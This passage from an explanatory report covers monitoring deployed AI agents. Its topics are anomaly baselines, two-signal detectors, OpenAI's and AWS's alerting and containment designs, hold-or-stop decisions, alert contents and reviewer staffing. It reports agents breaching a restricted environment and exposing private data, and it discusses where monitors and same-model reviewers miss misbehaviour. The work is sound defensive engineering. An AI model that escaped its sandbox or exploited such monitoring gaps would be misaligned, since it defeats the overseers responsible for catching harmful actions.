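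This result was calculated, not measured on agents, and the calculation assumes that the evidence of a bad refund appears in the refund call itself. If a lookup tool returned the wrong customer's identifier earlier in the run, the refund call may look normal. The company would also miss an agent that said it had issued a refund without requesting one, because there would be no high-risk call to check. It therefore still needs to check at the end of the task for promised actions that never happened.

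Separate baselines for each type of task can help when good runs differ between tasks. In Naagarajan and Streif's airline runs, failures tended to have longer transcripts than successes, with an AUROC of 0.740 for length. In retail, failures tended to be slightly shorter, and the AUROC was 0.456. A single rule that flags long runs would therefore help in airline tasks but do slightly worse than guessing in retail. The detector that compared wording scored 0.551 on both domains together, but 0.694 on airline runs alone and 0.612 on retail runs alone. Separating the domains barely improved the activation detector.

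Narrow baselines are also necessary because a detector may learn features that exist in only one set of data. Abbasi and colleagues trained detectors on one benchmark of hijacked agents and tested them on another, and the AUROCs were between 0.47 and 0.52, no better than guessing. One of these detectors reached 0.996 when trained and tested on the second benchmark. They found that surface features, such as fixed phrases in the attacks, could separate good runs from bad ones within each benchmark.

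Each separate baseline needs its own good runs. In one experiment, Naagarajan and Streif's activation detector kept an AUROC above 0.8 with only five successful runs as its reference. But a reference that is large enough to rank runs well may still be too small to set a strict threshold. If a detector flags none of *n* good runs, the 95% upper limit on its false-positive rate is about 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 good runs per baseline, or 30,000 for ten types of task. A rare task, such as the purge of old accounts, would never produce 3,000.

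### Requiring two signals

A detector can be set to flag a run only when two different signals both flag it. Suppose each signal flags 90% of bad runs and 3% of good ones, and their errors are independent. Requiring both lowers the false-positive rate to 0.03 × 0.03 = 0.09% and recall to 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. In 100,000 runs with 100 bad ones, this gives 81 correct flags and about 90 false ones, a precision of 47%, compared with 3% for either signal alone.

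The drop in false alarms in this example comes mostly from the two signals being independent. If both signals flagged the same good runs, requiring both would remove no false alarms. Pathak and colleagues' two detectors, XGBoost and SVDD, use the same 16 features, and SVDD missed every anomaly that XGBoost missed. Such detectors are likely to share false alarms too. Signals from different records are a better choice, such as an unusual sequence of calls and a mismatch in the payment log.

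Naagarajan and Streif measured the cost in recall on 144 failures, using activations and wording as the two signals:

| | Wording flagged the run | Wording did not |
|---|---|---|
| **Activations flagged the run** | 62 | 18 |
| **Activations did not** | 28 | 36 |

Requiring both signals would catch 62 failures (43%), compared with 80 for activations alone and 90 for wording alone. Accepting either one would catch 108 (75%) but raise more false alarms. The researchers do not report how often both signals flagged the same good run, so the gain in precision from requiring both is unknown, and 21 successful runs were too few to estimate it well. For high-risk actions, a company should make exceptions to a rule that requires both signals, such as alerting without a second signal when the payment log shows $105 and the returns system shows $25.

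A variant of this idea applies the second test only to runs that the first detector has flagged. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) found that between 39.4% and 57.9% of alarms from widely used agent safety monitors concerned safe runs. The researchers propose training a second model to find those false alarms, using runs that the monitor confidently passed as examples of safe behaviour. This avoids labelling alarms by hand, but they acknowledge that the examples may not resemble the false alarms. Safe runs that triggered an alarm probably looked more unusual than runs the monitor confidently passed.

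### Refitting after a change

A baseline describes how an agent behaved with a particular model, set of tools and group of users. When one of these changes, good runs can start to look anomalous. Suppose the number of calls in successful runs is normally distributed, with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2. A threshold of about 14.7 calls flags 1% of these runs. If a new model works just as well but averages 12 calls, the same threshold flags about 9% of its good runs. If failed runs lengthen by the same amount, the AUROC stays the same and doesn't reveal the problem. A company should therefore monitor the share of runs flagged, which would rise immediately.

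Naagarajan and Streif kept the same model but made its choices slightly more random, which lowered the activation detector's AUROC from 0.818 to 0.793. Refitting the detector on successful runs from the changed agent raised it to 0.814. The experiment measured ranking, not false alarms at a fixed threshold. A new model would always require a new reference for this detector, because the activations of different models are not comparable.

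A detector's performance also depends on who the agent is talking to. When the researchers replaced GPT-4o as the simulated customer with an open model, the AUROC of the wording detector fell from 0.805 to 0.547, while that of the activation detector rose slightly. A company that uses a commercial model through its provider usually has no access to activations, so it may have to rely on the wording detector, even though this change weakened it.

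New tools can disrupt a detector in the same way. Abbasi and colleagues hid some tool names at test time to simulate tools that were new to the detectors. Once fewer than about half of the calls used familiar tools, detectors that had ranked higher fell below the others. Also hiding some tool names during training largely removed this reversal, so a company can partly prepare for new tools before adding them.

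Refitting requires the company to gather runs from the new model and confirm that they are good before it has a reliable threshold. Naagarajan and Streif deliberately mixed unlabelled failures into the successful reference runs. With 30% failures added, the wording detector's AUROC fell from 0.857 to 0.753, while the activation detector's hardly changed. A company that refits automatically on last week's traffic could make a text-based detector treat the new model's mistakes as normal. Until it has checked enough runs against the database, it can keep using the exact checks and postconditions for high-risk actions, since the correct amount of a refund does not depend on which model requests it.

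## From a flag to an alert that someone acts on

A detector prevents harm only if a person or program responds to its flags. OpenAI monitors its customers' agents and can stop their conversations, while Amazon Web Services (AWS) advises companies on detecting and isolating their own agents. Both have described their designs publicly.

### OpenAI's monitoring of customers' agents

OpenAI added monitoring to all outside use of GPT-6 Astra with tools when it released the model in September 2026, and says this monitoring takes significant compute. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Misalignment monitoring*, the system checks whether an agent is following its user's instructions when it transfers or reads sensitive data or makes destructive changes. It reviews the model's reasoning and actions asynchronously, so the agent keeps working during the review.

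The system therefore looks for actions that the agent should not have taken, even if they worked. The guide describes no comparison with the customer's own records, so the system does not check whether a result was the expected one. It could detect that the $105 refund was wrong only if the conversation already contained the correct amount, $25.

The response to a flag depends on how the customer's application sends its requests. OpenAI can stop a conversation only if it can tell which requests belong together, for example because the application preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next.

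| Type of request | Alerts | Automatic stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Responses API, with requests linked into a conversation | yes | yes |
| Responses API, without such links | yes | no |
| Chat Completions API (another OpenAI interface) | no | no |

OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?* describes narrower coverage, listing only the linked requests as monitored. A customer whose requests are not linked should ask OpenAI whether they are monitored before relying on the alerts.

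Customers receive alerts through a webhook, a message that OpenAI sends to a web address the customer operates. The webhook only notifies, and setting one up does not turn on automatic stopping. When OpenAI does stop a conversation, the application's next request to the model returns HTTP 403 with the code "misalignment_policy_violation". If the model has already begun to reply, the error can also arrive partway through. The application should then do the following:

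1. Carry out no further actions from that conversation, and do not retry automatically.
2. Keep the request and response identifiers, the tool calls and the application's own records.
3. Show the error to the person responsible for the task, who compares the agent's actions with the intended work and reviews any changes already made.

An ordinary error alert would fire on the 403 error, but the action that caused concern may have returned a success status minutes earlier. Stopping the conversation does not undo that action. Some users of ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can review the findings and let the agent continue, but a stopped API conversation cannot resume.

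OpenAI publishes no detection or false-alarm rates in these documents, so customers have to measure false alarms on their own traffic. OpenAI says that a flag does not establish a mistake, and acknowledges in *How we measure alignment* that monitors may miss misbehaviour. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), the company warned that Astra's safeguards may interrupt legitimate work, including long-running agent tasks.

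### Amazon's guidance for a company's own agents

*AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies*, part of AWS's Well-Architected collection of recommended practices for customers, recommends recording each agent's behaviour for two to four weeks to establish a baseline. It then recommends updating the baseline weekly for agents that are still changing and monthly or less often for stable ones.

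The measurements should suit the type of agent. AWS's *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment* suggests counting outgoing emails and lookups across customers for a support agent, and commits (saved code changes) and commands for a coding agent. These counts could reveal an agent that suddenly opens hundreds of customer files. A single $105 refund would barely change the counts, so the shop still needs its check on the amount.

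AWS sends anomalies to three queues. A change in performance, such as slower replies, starts an automated investigation. A change in behaviour, such as an unusual choice of tools, goes to a person, and anything relevant to security is escalated immediately. AWS warns that treating every anomaly as equally urgent causes teams to ignore real problems.

When an anomaly passes a set severity, a program isolates the agent in this order:

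1. It saves the agent's memory, active sessions and pending operations.
2. It revokes the agent's credentials by attaching a rule that denies every request.
3. It notifies dependent programs, which switch to a safe fallback.

Saving the evidence before stopping the agent matters because its memory and pending operations may disappear when it stops. Revoking its credentials matters too, because otherwise someone could restart it with the same permissions. AWS recommends having more than one person approve the agent's return and testing the whole procedure every quarter.

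In this order, the agent keeps its access while the program saves the evidence, so an agent that deletes 50 records a second can delete another 1,000 during a 20-second snapshot. The harness can avoid this by refusing new tool calls as soon as the procedure starts. AWS says that automated isolation takes minutes, but neither page gives measured times, detection rates or false-alarm rates.

### Log, notify, hold or stop

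A company can respond to a flag by logging the event for later study, notifying someone, holding a proposed action until someone has reviewed it, or stopping the agent. Holding works only if the check runs before the action.

Let *p* be the chance that a flagged action is bad, *H* the harm that a hold would prevent, and *c* the cost of the review and delay. Holding is worthwhile when

*pH* > *c*.

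In the earlier calculation for checks limited to refunds, 5.4% of flagged refunds were bad. If each bad refund overpays a customer by $80, holding a flagged refund for review saves $4.32 on average, slightly more than the cost of a $4 review. If the shop instead reviews the refund afterwards and recovers half of the overpayments, the average saving falls to $2.16, which is less than the review costs. For a deletion that could cost $100,000, a hold is worth up to $1,000 even if the chance of a mistake is only 1%.

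The responses below follow from the same reasoning and are illustrations.

| Flag | Severity | Can someone reverse it? | Confidence | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A search of public pages took unusually many steps | low | nothing to reverse | low | log |
| An agent's note gives a customer the wrong membership level | moderate | yes, if caught soon | high | notify |
| A refund request exceeds the sum in the returns system | moderate | only briefly after sending | high | hold |
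| A planned purge looks unusual | high | only in part | low | hold |
| Emails are going to an undeclared address | high | no | high | stop |

Stopping suits the last case because the next email would do more harm. But an agent that stops halfway may have paid a refund without marking the return as complete. Where responders can't quickly tell whether an alert is real, the company needs a default response. SecurityWeek reports that urgent alerts at OpenAI page the security and research teams, who must pause the activity unless they can prove within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive.

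When too many actions are held for approval, people stop reading the requests carefully, as Gomes and McPeak observe in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, a post by the coding-tool company Cursor. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) reports that frustrated Codex users switch to a mode without any restrictions. OpenAI's alternative is to have a second agent review the held actions.

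In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox, the restricted area where Codex works freely. A second agent reviewed the other 720 and approved 713. After the seven refusals, Codex found a safer method in four cases and asked the user in three. Without the second agent, Codex would have asked the user about all 720. The snapshot does not show how many of the 713 approvals were mistakes.

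OpenAI's *Auto-review* lists destructive actions with a significant risk of irreversible damage among those the second agent should block. But a tool call that the company's policy already allows goes ahead without review. So a shop using a similar design would have to exclude refunds above the recorded sum from its general refund permission.

### When the action has already happened

An alert that arrives after an irreversible action can only limit further harm. If the shop's agent keeps overpaying customers by $80 each, a fast alert prevents most of the loss. But if the agent overpays only once and the shop can't recover the money, a fast alert doesn't reduce the loss.

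A well-staffed laboratory can respond to a continuing problem within minutes. In September 2026, an OpenAI model reached the live internet from an environment meant to be isolated. According to OpenAI, monitors flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later (The Tribune, *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*). OpenAI also tested the system on a simulation of July's attack on Hugging Face. The warning came about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, whereas the breach in the real attack came more than 30 hours after the escape. An alert can prevent most of the damage from such a slow attack, but it would come too late to stop the deletion of a database table, which can take less than a second.

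Stopping the agent also takes time. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, a system that OpenAI uses for its internal research jobs. Each time a job needs output from a model, the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. The model can keep producing output for up to 35 seconds after an order to stop. If Control Room fails, every request is denied, so the failure can't leave a job running unchecked.

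Disclosures of private data are especially hard to reverse. Srikumar and Nguyen report that in March 2026 an internal agent at Meta exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours before anyone caught it. A response in 18 minutes, as in the OpenAI case, would have cut the exposure to 18 minutes, but it could not have recalled any copies people had already made.

### What the alert should contain

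The person who receives an alert has to decide quickly whether the action was wrong and what to do about it. For the $105 refund, a useful alert could look like this:

| Part of the alert | Example |
|---|---|
| Action requested | at 14:02 the returns agent asked Stripe to refund this order's charge, without giving an amount |
| Expected result | one refund of $25 for the scarf |
| Observed result | one refund of $105, status "succeeded" |
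| Independent record | the returns system lists only the scarf as received; Stripe's own record shows $105 |
| What someone can still undo | try to cancel the refund on Stripe's website now; the harness is holding the agent's next two refunds |

The harness should record the expected result before the action, so that nobody has to reconstruct it from the agent's explanation. If the harness can't read one of the records, it should put "unknown" in the alert. For an improper read, it should name the file and the kind of data but leave out the contents, because copying them would expose the private data to more people.

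OpenAI's alerts contain much less. The webhook delivers only an identifier, which the application uses to fetch the alert. OpenAI's *Retrieve a safety alert* lists the alert's fields, including the time, the model, the request and response identifiers, and one of four categories. The categories are potentially unintended data transfer, data access, destructive activity, and "other". A "reason" field restates the category in words, but is empty for customers whose data OpenAI does not retain. No field gives the expected or observed result, so the customer's software has to add both from its own records.

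When the "request_paused" field is "true", OpenAI has registered a block, but the agent may not have stopped. The application still has to check which tool calls finished.

### How many people the review takes

The number of reviewers needed each day is

flags per day × minutes per flag / minutes one person can review in a day.

Suppose the shop's agent completes 100,000 runs a day, with one refund in each. In the earlier calculation, checks on the refunds alone flagged about 1,390 good refunds and 80 bad ones, or 1,470 in total. At five minutes per flag, a reviewer who spends six hours a day reviewing handles 72 flags, so the shop needs 21 reviewers on duty. Because each reviewer works five days a week, the shop has to employ 29 to cover all seven.

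With only 15 reviewers, the shop can handle 1,080 flags a day, so the backlog grows by 390 each day. After a week, 2,730 flags are waiting, and a new one waits about two and a half days, by which time it is probably too late to cancel a refund. The reviewers could keep up by spending less than four minutes on each flag, but they would probably miss more bad refunds.

Security operations centres, the teams that watch company networks for attacks, already have this problem. Under the definition in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), alert fatigue begins when the false-positive rate, the share of alerts that nobody investigates, or the growth of the backlog exceeds what the team can tolerate. *Cutting the Fuse* (2025) cites over 17,000 alerts a week for a typical large company, more than half of them false. If each alert takes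 five minutes and each person reviews for 30 hours a week, reviewing them all takes about 47 people. Srikumar and Nguyen cite a burnout rate of 71% among staff in these centres.

Codenotary says its product monitors more than three million agent interactions a day and flags about 7% of them, according to Techzine. This vendor claim is unverified. If it is accurate, the product raises about 210,000 flags a day across all customers, and reviewing each for five minutes would take about 2,900 people. The flags include excessive computing use and repeated retries, and Codenotary doesn't say how many were real problems, so the 7% figure is weak evidence of how often agents do harm.

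A company can reduce the work by grouping flags with the same cause. If a payment provider adds a field to its replies and 500 refunds fail a learned check, one alert listing all 500 is enough. Turning off a noisy rule also helps, but *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) finds that such exceptions accumulate and persist in security teams' rule sets. The company should therefore give each exception an owner and an expiry date, so that rules do not stay off for years.

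### Reviewing flags with another model

Few companies can hire 29 people to check refunds, so many will have a model sort the flags first. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes how OpenAI does this in stages for its own agents. In most settings, a fast screen reads the model's activations and is tuned to miss less, even if that means some false alarms. A second model then reviews the flagged agent's recent conversation and tool calls. If it also finds a problem, an investigating agent reconstructs the events and can run code to examine the evidence.

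Monitoring uses less computing when the more demanding stages run only on flagged activity. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic cut the computing overhead of one of its safety filters from 23% to about 1% this way. OpenAI's monitoring still uses about 20% as much computing as the work it monitors, according to SecurityWeek.

Staged review can leave very few cases for people. *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks* (Ellis, 2026) reports that an earlier version of OpenAI's internal system checked tens of millions of runs over five months and produced about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts for people to review, or roughly seven a day. Many of these came from deliberate tests. The number could be low because the agents rarely misbehaved or because the monitor missed most cases. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI acknowledged it could not yet confidently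 measure how much the monitor missed on real traffic.

For the shop, suppose a reviewing model correctly closes 90% of the false flags and wrongly closes 10% of the real ones. People then receive 139 false flags and 72 real ones a day, which takes three reviewers instead of 21, but the model also closes eight real flags a day. Both rates are assumptions, and the share of real flags wrongly closed matters most.

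That share could be high if the reviewer resembles the agent. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, 2025) explains that OpenAI uses the same Codex model to write and review code. If the model misunderstands a customer's request, it may make the same mistake in both roles. Over 80% of developers' reactions to its reviews were positive, but this figure doesn't measure how many faults it misses, because developers can react only to the comments it makes.

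A second review adds nothing if it misses the same errors as the agent. No published description of OpenAI's monitoring includes a measurement of this overlap. Using a model from another company may reduce it, but if both models read the same incomplete trace, they still lack the same evidence.

Better evidence is a more reliable remedy, as it was for the LLM judge that received the results of Dip and colleagues' extra queries. The shop's reviewing model should receive the payment log and the returns record with each flag, and it can close the flag if the two agree. If they disagree, as they do for the $105 refund, ordinary code can send the alert to a person, and the model should not be able to close it.

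People should also check some of the flags that the model closes. OpenAI does something similar at its first stage, sending a random 5% of the activity that passes the screen to the next reviewer. In the shop, 5% of the closed flags would be about 63 a day, which would require one more reviewer. With eight wrongly closed cases a day, the sample would contain one every two and a half days on average. If shared blind spots raised the number to 32, the sample would contain one or two a day, and the shop would soon notice the change. The sample has to go to people, or to a program that reads independent records, because another copy of the same model could overlook the same cases.
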